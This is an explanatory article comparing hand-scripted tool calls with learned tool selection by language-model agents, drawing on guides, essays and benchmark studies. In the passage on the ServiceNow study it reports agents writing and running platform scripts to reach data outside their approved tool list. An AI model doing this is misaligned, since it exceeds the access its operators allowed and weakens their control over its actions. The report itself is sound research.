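# Scripted tool calls and learned tool selection: why hand-written integrations do not scale to general AI capability

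## What is a scripted tool call, and what is the alternative?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot look up an exchange rate, read a company's expense records or send an email. Developers therefore give it tools, which are outside functions or services that run at the model's request, such as a web search, a calculator or a database query. Somebody or something must then decide which tool runs, when, and on what input.

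A script is a sequence of tool calls, with the conditions that govern them, that a programmer writes before any request comes in. The alternative is an agent, a model that repeatedly chooses its next tool call after seeing the result of the last one. AI developers commonly argue that even if scripts work well on a single task, they cannot make AI generally capable, because people bring more kinds of task than anyone can script.

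### How a tool call works

A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model only writes the request, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries it out.

The developer first describes each tool by writing its name, a sentence or two on when to use it, and the format of its arguments. Together, these descriptions form the tool catalogue, which the harness sends to the model with the user's message. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers using its GPT models, the descriptions go into the model's instructions as text, so they take up space and cost money like any other input.

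The model then produces either an answer or a tool call. A request for one employee's expenses might look like this:

```
{"name": "get_expenses",
 "arguments": {"user_id": "emp_123", "quarter": "Q3"}}
```

So far the model has only written a request for the expenses. The harness has to recognise the text as a request, run the function with those arguments, add the result to the conversation and call the model again. The model may then answer, or ask for another tool, in which case the cycle repeats. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, describes this as a loop with one condition. Each reply includes a code for why the model stopped. If the code means "waiting for a tool", the harness runs the tool and continues. Any other code, whether for a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal, ends the loop.

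The model never runs the tool directly. Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the surrounding system, or harness, holds the code, service addresses and passwords. The model sees only the tool's description and the results that come back. A poor description can therefore make a good tool ineffective, and the harness can block calls that its developer does not want to allow.

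### Five decisions

Making a tool call involves at least five decisions: whether to call a tool, which tool to call, what arguments to pass, what order to make the calls in if there are several, and when to stop.

An agent has to decide whether to call a tool at all, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of a user asking "Should I bring an umbrella today?" The agent might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. It also has to decide which tool to call, which is harder when tools have similar names, as with one function that notifies a user and another that notifies a channel. Tool selection consists of these two decisions. The agent also has to fill in the arguments, and a tool's description may not specify whether a due date should be written as "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". When one call needs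 something that another returns, the agent has to make the calls in the right order. Finally, it has to decide when to stop, since stopping too early gives an incomplete answer and stopping too late wastes time and money.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments as the most common tool-call failures.

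### One question, answered both ways

The same Anthropic article gives a simple example. A manager asks, "Which team members exceeded their Q3 travel budget?" The company has three tools. `get_team_members` takes a department and returns its people with their IDs and job levels. `get_expenses` takes a person's ID and a quarter and returns that person's expense lines. `get_budget_by_level` takes a job level and returns its spending limit.

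A programmer who expects this question every quarter can answer it with a short script:

```
team = get_team_members("engineering")
for each person in team:
    spent = sum of get_expenses(person.id, "Q3")
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person.level)
    if spent > limit:
        report person.name, spent, limit
```

The programmer has made all five decisions in the script, and no language model takes part. The script always calls these three tools in this order, and it stops after the last person on the list.

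An agent receives the manager's question and the three descriptions, with no sequence. A typical run goes as follows.

1. It calls `get_team_members("engineering")` and gets back 20 people.
2. It calls `get_expenses` 20 times, once per person, and gets back more than 2,000 lines of flights, hotels and meals.
3. It calls `get_budget_by_level` once for each job level on the list.
4. It makes no further call, adds up each person's lines, compares the totals with the limits and writes the answer.

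Another run might fetch the limits first, or begin by asking which department the manager means. For the question as it stands, the agent is the worse choice. It has to total 2,000 lines by reading them, which Anthropic calls slow and error-prone, whereas the script's arithmetic is exact and comes out the same every time. (A model can also write code like the script above and have the harness run it, which removes much of this handicap.)

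The comparison changes when the question changes. Suppose the manager adds "including contractors", but `get_team_members` returns only employees. The script can't take the extra words as input. If someone runs it anyway, it reports the employees who overspent, and nothing in the output shows that the contractors are missing. To fix this, a programmer has to find the contractor records, write a call that fetches them, and decide what limit applies to people with no job level.

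The agent receives the word "contractors" along with the rest of the request. If the catalogue contains a tool that lists contractors, the agent can use it, though nobody planned for the two tools to work together. Without such a tool, the agent can't include contractors any more than the script can. At best it tells the manager so, and at worst it answers for employees alone without mentioning that contractors are missing.

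Or suppose the company opens an office in Europe and some expenses now arrive in euros. An employee with a limit of $5,000 has spent $3,000 and €1,900. The script adds the numbers without converting them, gets 4,900 and lets the employee pass. At a rate of $1.10 to the euro, the true total is $5,090, which is over the limit. The script gives no error message because it doesn't check the currency. An agent reading the same lines may spot the euro sign and convert the amounts, using an exchange-rate tool if it has one or a remembered rate, possibly out of date, if it doesn't. It may also miss one euro entry among 2,000 lines. Once a programmer hears of the problem, they can fix the script permanently with a line or two of code, while the agent has to get the conversion right again every quarter.

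Coverage is the share of requested tasks that a set of scripts or tools can carry out. The success rate is the share of tasks that a system completes correctly, according to the check used in the test. The script does not cover the contractor request, and whether the agent does depends on the catalogue. The agent's coverage includes the euro expenses, but it may still convert them incorrectly.

### Most systems lie in between

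Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths set by a developer, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A workflow can still involve a good deal of model judgement. In one common pattern, a model classifies each incoming customer message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, then passes it to a branch whose steps a programmer has fixed.

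| Decision | Script | Model sorts requests into fixed branches | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | Programmer | Programmer, branch by branch | Model |
| Which tool | Programmer | Model picks the branch, programmer the tools in it | Model |
| Arguments | Programmer, with blanks filled from the request | Often a model, within a set form | Model |
| Order | Programmer | Programmer | Model |
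| When to stop | Programmer | Programmer | Model, up to a limit in the harness |

Some researchers call a system autonomous only if a model determines how many model calls a task takes, according to Weber's survey of 22 systems from research papers and company documents. A system that sorts requests into fixed branches fails this test. The coding assistants of four major providers pass because they all run a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, checks the result and repeats until it judges the work complete.

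Developers can also take individual decisions away from an agent. OpenAI offers settings that force the model to call at least one tool, force it to call a particular one, limit it to a subset of the tools, or forbid tools altogether. The company also advises developers to merge functions that always run one after the other, and not to make the model fill in arguments the program already has. Taken to its limit, this advice would turn the whole travel-budget script into a single tool, perhaps named `check_travel_budget`. The agent would then decide only whether the manager's question calls for the tool, and for which department and quarter. Because an agent can call scripts in this way, it is more useful to ask whether each decision is scripted than whether the whole product is.

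Anthropic advises starting with the simplest design that works. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for open-ended problems where no one can predict the number of steps. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

### Where hand-written tool use came from

The practice is older than today's language models, and voice assistants made it familiar. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* explains that a developer adds an ability to Alexa by listing intents (the actions a user may want), slots (the details that vary) and sample phrases. A travel skill might have an intent called PlanMyTrip with slots for two cities and a date. When a user asks to plan a trip from Seattle to Portland on Friday, Amazon's software matches the sentence to the intent, fills the slots and passes them to the developer's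 code. Users can vary their wording somewhat, but only the developer can add actions, and Amazon limits each skill to 250 intents.

Offices had their own version, robotic process automation (RPA), in which a script repeats the clicks and keystrokes a clerk would make in other programs. It suits old software that has no other interface for automation. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on how agents should handle errors, describes RPA robots as brittle and liable to fail when a button moves or a form field is renamed. But Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, found that a script was more accurate, faster and cheaper than an agent on a laboratory website that did not change. The two approaches have since begun to merge, and Weber notes that many established automation platforms now let customers insert a model as one step in a process.

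Once language models arrived, people began building pipelines of model calls. *AI Chains* (2021) introduced a system that feeds the output of one model step into the next and lets the user edit the steps. Its users got better results and felt more in control. *PromptChainer* (2022), from the same researchers, let people build such chains in a visual editor. The four designers and developers who tried it on their own ideas had to debug both single steps and whole chains. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) connected language models to separate modules for knowledge and exact reasoning, an early form of what developers now call tool use.

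Somebody still had to write the code that connects a model to each outside service, whether a script or an agent used it. "Every new data source requires its own custom implementation," Anthropic wrote in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, which launched a common standard through which software offers its tools to any compatible model. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the owner of an expense database writes one MCP server, a small program that lists the available functions and accepts calls to them, and every compatible application can then use it. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in the company's own directory. MCP standardises the connection but does not settle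 the five decisions, so both scripts and agents can call tools through it.

### The thesis and its three claims

The thesis is that hand-written tool use cannot scale to general AI capability and that learned tool use can replace it. It combines three claims, and the evidence may be good for one but poor for another.

One claim is that however many scripts a company writes, some requests will fall outside them, as happened with the contractors. This claim is strongest if new tasks turn up faster than programmers can write scripts for them, and it can hold even if every existing script does its job well.

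Scripts also break when the software or data around them changes, because they encode assumptions about both. Some failures are obvious, such as when a renamed field halts the program. Others are easy to miss, as in the euro expenses example, where the script keeps running but produces wrong answers. How much this matters depends on how often things change and how much work each repair takes.

The last claim, that learned selection can replace scripts, is the most ambitious, and it does not follow from the other two. A model can learn to select tools through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as records of correct tool calls. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and training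 makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so nobody has to supply the right sequence of calls. Either method might produce a model that handles contractors and euros without anyone writing a rule for them. But to replace the travel-budget script, the model would have to do that and also answer the ordinary quarterly question correctly nearly every time, at a price the company will pay.

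## Why does scripting work outgrow the tasks it covers?

A programmer could probably add contractors to the travel-budget script in an afternoon, and no single addition like that is hard. But according to the argument against scripts, the additions never end. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People bring a general-purpose assistant a huge variety of tasks, and rare tasks make up a large share of what they ask for.
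2. A script handles only the cases that its programmer foresaw.
3. Every script takes human work to write, and more work to keep running.
4. A model can learn to choose tool calls for tasks that nobody scripted, and it gets better at this as developers train it with more computation.

**Conclusion:** hand-written scripts cannot make a system generally capable, and learned tool selection can.

Variety, foresight and cost support only the first half of that conclusion. For the second half, many writers cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on why general methods consistently outperform hand-built ones in AI research.

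### Counting the sequences

If a system has T tools and a task takes a chain of L calls, there are up to T^L possible sequences, because each call can use any of the tools. The three travel tools allow 27 chains of three calls. For chains of five calls, 20 tools allow 3.2 million sequences and 200 tools allow 320 billion. These counts don't include the choice of arguments for each call.

T^L is an upper bound on the number of scripts needed, because most of the 3.2 million sequences are useless and one script can cover many of the rest. The loop in the travel-budget script, for example, works for a team of 20 or 200. The formula still helps explain why adding a tool takes more work for a programmer than for an agent. An agent with 20 tools picks one of them at each of five steps, without listing the possible sequences. A twenty-first tool adds one entry to the agent's catalogue, whereas the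 programmer has to work out which existing scripts should use the tool and then rewrite them.

People who design workflows by hand try very few of the possible designs. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) studies workflows in which several model calls with set roles pass work to one another. It collected 28,568 of them, all of which ran, for just 26 reasoning tasks, and notes that manual studies typically compare three to five patterns. *BayesFlow* (2026), which has models generate workflows, calls the expertise needed for manual design a significant bottleneck to adoption.

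### Rare requests

The number of possible tasks matters less than how often people ask for each one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there are a million types of task and that their frequencies are proportional to 1/rank. The second most common task then comes up half as often as the most common, and the hundredth comes up a hundredth as often. If programmers script the k most common tasks, the share of requests they cover is:

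```
coverage(k) = (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1,000,000)
```

For the top 1,000 tasks, coverage is 7.49/14.39, or about 52%. Each doubling of k adds roughly 0.69 to the numerator, which raises coverage by about five percentage points. The first doubling takes another 1,000 scripts, the next 2,000, and the one after that 4,000. Covering 90% of requests would take about 237,000 scripts.

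Demand may be far more concentrated than assumed here. The last column shows that a small change in this assumption makes a large difference.

| Scripts written, most common tasks first | Coverage if frequency falls as 1/rank | Coverage if frequency falls as 1/rank^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 76% |
| 100 | 36% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99% |

On the steeper curve, a hundred scripts handle most requests, and the case for replacing them is weak. Many products probably sit near that curve. Browser Use, a company whose agents operate web browsers, wrote its own code for connecting to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* (Zunic, 2025) reports that those three connectors cover 95% of the company's use cases. That figure counts model providers at one firm and doesn't directly measure tasks, but a payroll department's requests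 may well be just as concentrated in a few types.

A compromise between scripting and learned selection also suits demand that is concentrated on a few kinds of task. *FlowBank* (2026) prepares a small set of complementary workflows in advance and trains a selector to pick the best one for each query. The selector can handle wording that no programmer expected, but it can only choose among existing workflows.

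An assistant open to any request can't count on the steeper curve, but its rare requests are hard for learned systems too. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), an essay on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that language has the same lopsided pattern. Almost any large sample of text includes the common cases but misses a long tail of rare ones, and developers don't know which patterns they have missed. Similarly, in a mathematical model by the economist Joshua Gans, which Econlib described in February 2026, larger AI systems do better on average but still fail unexpectedly. An agent's success rate may therefore be lowest on the requests that scripts don't cover.

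### Foreseeing each case

Before writing a script, a programmer has to know that the task exists and what its steps are, but companies are often vague about the steps. On the blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick (2025) describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped what their own companies did. They found processes whose output nobody used and semi-official ways around the official processes. Mollick argues that ordinary automation needs clear rules, which many organisations don't have. He suggests that a company might instead define what a good sales report looks like and train an AI to produce one by whatever method works. He leaves open whether that will succeed.

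Breunig, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), doubts that most organisations can define a good result any better than they can describe their processes. If a company has never decided what travel limit applies to contractors, for instance, an agent cannot look it up. Learned selection spares people from planning the steps, but they still have to decide what result they want.

Somebody also has to build the tools. In *On Engineering AI Systems that Endure The Bitter Lesson*, Khattab (2025) told a conference of AI engineers that a model won't "magically collect all the structure and tools specific to your application". Browser Use's experience weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The company first gave its agents a short list of actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. It later gave them direct access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the low-level interface that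 other programs use to control Chrome, and let them edit their own helper code.

Zunic's follow-up, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* (2026), describes an agent that had to upload a file and found no function for it. The agent wrote one, adding seven lines to the helper file. When a 12 MB file then exceeded the connection's limit of about 10 MB, the agent switched to sending the file in pieces. Nobody at the company had planned either step. These are a vendor's anecdotes about its own product, reported without a count of failures. The agent also had a complete control interface to build on, which Chrome's developers had written. However well a model writes functions, it can't use an expense database it has no access to.

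Not every company will want an agent that extends its own powers. Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, recommends giving a model wide freedom during training but allowing it only an explicit list of tools once it acts on real systems. A company that follows this advice has to foresee which tools its agent will need, but it can let the model decide the order in which to call them.

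### Upkeep

Scripts need repairs as well as additions. Take another illustration with invented numbers: a company maintains 200 integrations, the pieces of code that connect its scripts to outside services, and each has a 2% chance of breaking in any month. On average four need repair every month, and a month with no breakage at all comes along less than 2% of the time. If a script depends on five of them and nobody attends to it, the chance that it still works after a month is 0.98^5, or about 0.90. After a year it is about 0.30. (This treats breakages as independent of one another.)

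On the flatter demand curve, repair work grows much faster than the share of requests the scripts serve. Repairs grow in proportion to the number of integrations. If new scripts bring new integrations at the same rate as old ones, going from 1,000 scripts to 2,000 doubles the monthly repairs and adds five percentage points of coverage. Adding another five points takes 4,000 scripts, which doubles the repairs again.

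Browser Use had this problem on a small scale. Its engineers wrote handlers for ten ways a Chrome tab can crash, and had to keep them all compatible with Chrome's internals. According to Zunic, the company dropped the handlers once its agents could read the error message, reconnect and try again.

Part of the upkeep comes from the lack of a common standard rather than from scripting itself. Suppose 10 applications each need to reach 200 services. Without a standard, developers write a separate connector for every pair, or 2,000 in total (M×N). If every application and service supports one standard, such as MCP, they need only 210 implementations (M+N). When 2% of the services change in a month, developers have 40 connectors to repair without the standard and four implementations to repair with it. A standard can therefore largely solve the M×N problem for both scripts and agents.

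A standard only defines how tools connect, so it doesn't change how much scripting is needed to cover the tasks. A script can still break when a field is renamed, but an agent reads the current tool descriptions and may use the new name.

Agents also need upkeep. Khattab notes that a provider can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and that each new model has quirks that require engineers to revise their instructions. Lee advises teams to expect a harness to last 90 days. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in an interview quoted by Versolexis that no part of the program had existed six months earlier. Rewriting a harness every few months is hardly less work than fixing four integrations a month, but one rewrite can improve every task the agent handles, while a repaired integration helps only the scripts that use it.

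Models can now write and repair scripts too, which makes each one cheaper. But cheaper scripts do nothing for a request that nobody expected.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, based his essay on 70 years of AI research. The cost of computation fell exponentially throughout that period, yet researchers mostly worked as if the amount available to them were fixed. With a fixed amount, the natural way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. According to Sutton, doing so always helps in the short term but later stops helping and even holds the work back, and the breakthrough finally comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation.

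His cases come from four fields. In chess, a program that searched enormous numbers of possible moves beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed features.

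Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows. He argues that because the world's complexity is endless, developers should build in only the methods for discovering it. He writes that using human knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", but in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is taken from the other.

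The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that image-recognition networks succeed partly because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and that people also have to assemble and label the training images. In his view, Sutton's favoured methods move human ingenuity to another part of the work, where it goes uncounted. The same applies to a model that learns to use tools, since people have to supply its practice tasks and the checks that score them. That work is worth doing if it improves performance on tasks outside the practice set, whereas a script for the quarterly budget question will never improve performance on other tasks.

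Breunig offers chess as a counterexample. Stockfish, the strongest program since 2020, combines conventional search with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than the largest used by its rival Leela, and it runs on a phone. This shows that the best system need not use the most computation. It is weaker evidence for hand-written knowledge, because search is one of Sutton's two methods and Stockfish overtook Leela only after a learned network took over judging positions.

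### From chess to agents

Sutton wrote about research methods, but others have since extended his lesson to agents. The engineer Lance Martin (2025) gives the most concrete account. In late 2024, he released a workflow for writing research reports. One model call divided the request into sections, and workers then researched and wrote them in parallel. He left out tool calling because models did it unreliably. Models improved at it within months, but the workflow couldn't take advantage of the improvement. It still divided every request into sections, whether or not that suited the question.

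Martin switched to agents that could plan their own research, but he still had each one write its own section, and the reports stayed disjointed. The system reached 43.5 on the Deep Research Bench test, which put it in the top ten, only after he moved all the writing to a single final step. He gives no scores for the earlier versions, so the size of the gain is unknown. He draws on AI researcher Hyung Won Chung's rule that developers should add the structure that current computation and data require, then remove it later because it will get in the way.

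Others report the same trend. *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age* (Raykar, 2025) says the standing instructions in OpenAI's coding tool shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 when GPT-5 Codex was released. *SimpleEvol* (2026), on using language models to devise problem-solving rules, cites Sutton in arguing that extra human-designed machinery doesn't reliably improve results. Mollick gave the same chart-making task to Manus, an agent with elaborate hand-written instructions, and to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained on the quality of its final results. Both produced the chart. When he asked for a working spreadsheet, ChatGPT's worked and Manus's had errors, though a single trial is weak evidence.

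Sutton himself may not support this argument. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he was unsure whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning on tool use is somewhat closer to this, since the model learns from its own attempts. But when Patel suggested language models as the starting point, Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice.

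Khattab, who built DSPy, a framework for programming with language models, has a more basic reply: Sutton is concerned with maximising intelligence, but people write software for a different reason. Khattab describes intelligence as the ability to figure things out quickly in a new environment. He observes that the world already has eight billion people with general intelligence and that they are unreliable, so engineers deliberately remove discretion where a system has to behave the same way every time. He thinks the mistake is hard-coding too early and in too much detail. His example is obscure code that computes a square root by manipulating the number format of one old machine. A programmer who just asks for a square root gets the right answer on any machine, and benefits when someone finds a faster method.

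In code, a guess about how a model works best looks much like a company policy. Martin's rule that every report must start as a list of sections was such a guess, and it went out of date within months. The rule that an employee may not exceed the limit for their job level is company policy, and a better model is no reason to delete it. Raykar likewise expects some parts of a system, such as retrying a failed call, to gain nothing from more computation, and he would keep a fixed design for a simple step like matching address records.

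The defensible argument is narrower than the one in the four premises. Scripting can be sound engineering for tasks that a company knows in advance, especially if a few of them account for most of the demand. It fails as a route to general capability because each additional group of rare requests takes more work to cover than the last, and someone has to foresee every case. Whether learned selection succeeds where scripts fail depends on how often agents get unfamiliar tasks right, which can't be determined from the arithmetic or the history of chess.

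## Do hand-built tool catalogues and pipelines hold up in practice?

Even agents depend on a lot of manual work. People decide which tools go into an agent's catalogue, keep those tools working when the services behind them change, and write the harness that runs the agent's loop. A catalogue can lack a tool that a request needs, a tool can stop working, and a harness built for last year's model may not suit this year's. Researchers have measured all of these problems, though mostly with agents rather than fixed scripts.

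### What 83 tools leave out

Researchers at ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT support and other internal company services, asked whether agents need specially made tools at all. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) assembled 729 office tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow's own (330 tasks), GitLab, where programmers store and review code (192), and ERPNext, which handles a company's orders and invoices (207). Tasks included ordering a device, sorting a list and creating a set of linked records. After each attempt, a program checked the platform for the requested result.

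Each model attempted the tasks in three ways. With a catalogue, it could call only the tools that an MCP server listed, which numbered 83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. The researchers used popular open-source servers without modifying them. With a browser, the model clicked and typed as a person would. With a terminal, it could type commands to send any request that the platform's application programming interface (API) accepts. An API is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, and a typical MCP tool wraps one of them. The table gives the lowest and highest results among four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

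| Access | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All 729 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool catalogue | 11.5–18.5% | 45.2–48.9% | 55.6–68.9% | 32.9–39.2% | $0.11–0.58 |
| Browser | 62.1–77.6% | 81.4–84.6% | 61.8–81.6% | 68.9–79.9% | $0.43–3.97 |
| Terminal | 73.6–79.1% | 71.3–80.2% | 67.6–76.8% | 72.7–78.7% | $0.09–1.22 |

Agents did worst with the largest tool catalogue and best with the smallest. One ServiceNow task was to order an iPad Pro. The agent with the tool catalogue found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket and failed. The agent with the terminal made formatting mistakes and tried addresses that did not exist, but it worked around both and placed the order.

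Much of this is due to missing tools. The MCP server for ServiceNow had no tool for ordering from the company's catalogue, reading a dashboard chart or working with hardware records, among other things, and these gaps made 210 of the 330 tasks impossible. The available tools covered 36% of tasks on ServiceNow and 61% across the three platforms. When the researchers scored the agents on only the 444 tasks for which suitable tools existed, success with the tool catalogue rose to between 51.6% and 60.0%, and the terminal's lead shrank from 35–40 points to 15–22.

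Missing tools thus account for roughly half the gap. The rest could come from poor choices by the model or from tools that are too narrow, and the evidence points mainly to narrow tools. A tool that creates an incident report may accept only a handful of the dozens of fields the API accepts, so a model that chooses the right tool still can't complete a task that needs one of the other fields.

Bechard and colleagues then replaced the whole catalogue with one tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which sends any request to the platform's API. The agent had no terminal and nowhere to save files. Across all 729 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 32.9% to 73.5% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 39.2% to 79.2%. Both models did about as well as they had with a terminal, at lower cost. Evidently, they could work out which operation a task needed once they were able to request it.

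The swap also removed the long list of similar tools, which might have confused the models. But length alone can't explain the failures. GitLab's catalogue was almost as long as ServiceNow's, yet on tasks that the tools covered, agents succeeded 67% to 71% of the time on GitLab and 24% to 39% on ServiceNow. Agents probably did well with ERPNext's seven tools because those tools can create, read or update any type of record.

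Replacing Qwen-3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, with the better Gemini 3.1 Pro raised success by 23 points when the models used a terminal but by only 5 when they used the catalogue.

The catalogue was also not a dependable safeguard. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent created and ran a script on the platform to reach data that no listed tool provided. An approved list of tools, which Lee recommends for agents that act on real systems, is a weak limit if one of the tools can run code.

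Wider access has limits too. Ten ServiceNow tasks required an administrator to act as another user, a feature that depends on browser cookies. The terminal agent failed all of them, while the browser agent succeeded 95% of the time. With Sonnet, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent could not, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent could not. An agent that always picked the better tool for each task would have reached 89%. When the researchers gave the models both tools, Opus reached 83%, but Sonnet scored 72%, no better than with either alone, because it used the browser for jobs that the terminal does faster.

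The study covers three off-the-shelf catalogues, and the researchers accept that a more complete server could narrow the gap. Most tasks took only a few API calls on a single system. The study's conclusion that companies should build on platform APIs would also benefit a firm that sells a platform. The models chose their own calls throughout, so the study can't show how a fixed sequence would have done on the same tasks.

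Even so, the people who built these catalogues, like people who write scripts, had to foresee what users would ask for, down to the individual field. One general tool avoids most of that work. It also lets the agent do anything its account permits, so Bechard and colleagues would restrict the account instead of the list of tools.

### How quickly tools stop working

A tool that works today may fail next month. ToolBench, a test from 2023, asks models to use a large collection of real online services. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, tried those services again and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the others returned errors, and some lacked authorisation. A language model had written the calls, so a few of the failures may have been its own mistakes. When the researchers switched off up to half of the working tools, agents' scores fell considerably, even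 though they could choose other tools.

MCP servers also decay. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked servers from 1,869 projects on the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, a net loss of about 3% of the working servers each week, or 12% a month. That is six times the rate in the invented example of 200 integrations. At this rate, a script that relied on five such servers would have only an even chance of still working after a month, and so would an agent that needed the same five.

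More than a quarter of these servers failed in the first week, which suggests that many were not being maintained. Services with paying customers probably fail less often. But tools also change when their developers are active. Liu and colleagues examined the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

Scripts that automate office software break even though the software has support teams and contracts behind it. For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) interviewed leaders at a hospital and a large business-to-business company that had both tried robotic process automation. The hospital spent about 18 months on a bot that handled two billing workflows for one insurer and one department. Quarterly updates to the patient-record system and constant changes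 to insurers' websites kept breaking it, until the hospital built a custom API for the bot to use. The bot saved about a fifth of one person's working time.

The company's scripted bot got 60% of invoices right at first, took six months to reach 95%, and needed two full-time employees to monitor it. Despite this upkeep, it let five people do work that had previously taken 20. The company still chose not to automate anything else this way, because the project had taken a year and about $250,000 in outside fees.

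Two organisations are too few to establish a general breakage rate, and the researchers were proposing an AI replacement, which at the time completed only 40% of 30 test tasks. The wider literature is divided. Among the works covered by the review *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), one describes bots as unable to adapt to a changing environment, while two others describe them as flexible and easy to modify.

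### What a change does to scripts and to agents

A renamed field can break a script, but even small models usually pick up the new name from the tool's description. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 requests that each needed one tool call. Changing the format of the arguments, including the names of fields, lowered its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and rewording the tool's description lowered it by 1.3, but both drops are small enough to be noise.

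Adding a second tool with a similar description lowered the agent's score by 4.7 points. Agents are therefore vulnerable to the addition of tools they might use instead of the original. The extra tool would not have affected a script, which is vulnerable to the loss of something it uses.

Liu and colleagues found much the same with larger models and longer tasks. They had a language model edit 123 MCP servers over up to five rounds, making the kinds of changes they had seen in real servers while keeping the old functions working. On a ten-point scale of task completion, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6 fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool lowered scores by about one point, but removing tools or parameters made almost no difference.

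Rewording a description lowered the score by 0.8 points, a much larger effect than Chattopadhyay and colleagues found. The length of the tasks may explain the difference, since these needed more than four calls on average and offered about 26 tools. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it gave the ticket tool the two city names and got back every train between them. The edited description added that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up codes and searched only one station in each city, and its score fell from 10 to 5. A script would have kept using the city names, which still worked.

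Another language model assigned these scores, and the edits were artificial. Liu and colleagues also tested real older versions of 50 servers, on which GPT-5.4 scored 12% lower than on the current ones. So results depend on the version, but this comparison doesn't show that updates make agents worse.

A little hand-written code can recover much of the lost accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a checker that compares each call with the tool's current description. If a name or required field is missing or wrong, the checker returns the specific errors and the model tries again. With changed tools, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on the 300 requests, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another 200 where the changes were more severe. A second try without the error report added only one or two points. The checker uses more computation, but nobody needs to rewrite it when a tool changes, because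 it reads the current description.

Agents' results also vary between runs when nothing has changed. On the laboratory website that Schulz and colleagues used, the agent missed five of 71 medical reports in one run and none a week later. The script found all 71 both times, although it also downloaded a few wrong documents until its programmers corrected how it read the page.

### Plain and elaborate harnesses

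Martin's report-writing workflow, which couldn't benefit from newer models, is a single case. Coding agents allow a broader test, because researchers can run the same model in a plain harness and in an elaborate one. The usual plain harness is mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python whose only tool is the command line.

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on real problems that users reported in public software projects. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, a gain of 24 points from changing the model. OpenHands, a far richer harness, solved 77.6% with Opus 4.5, less than one point more than mini-SWE-agent with the same model.

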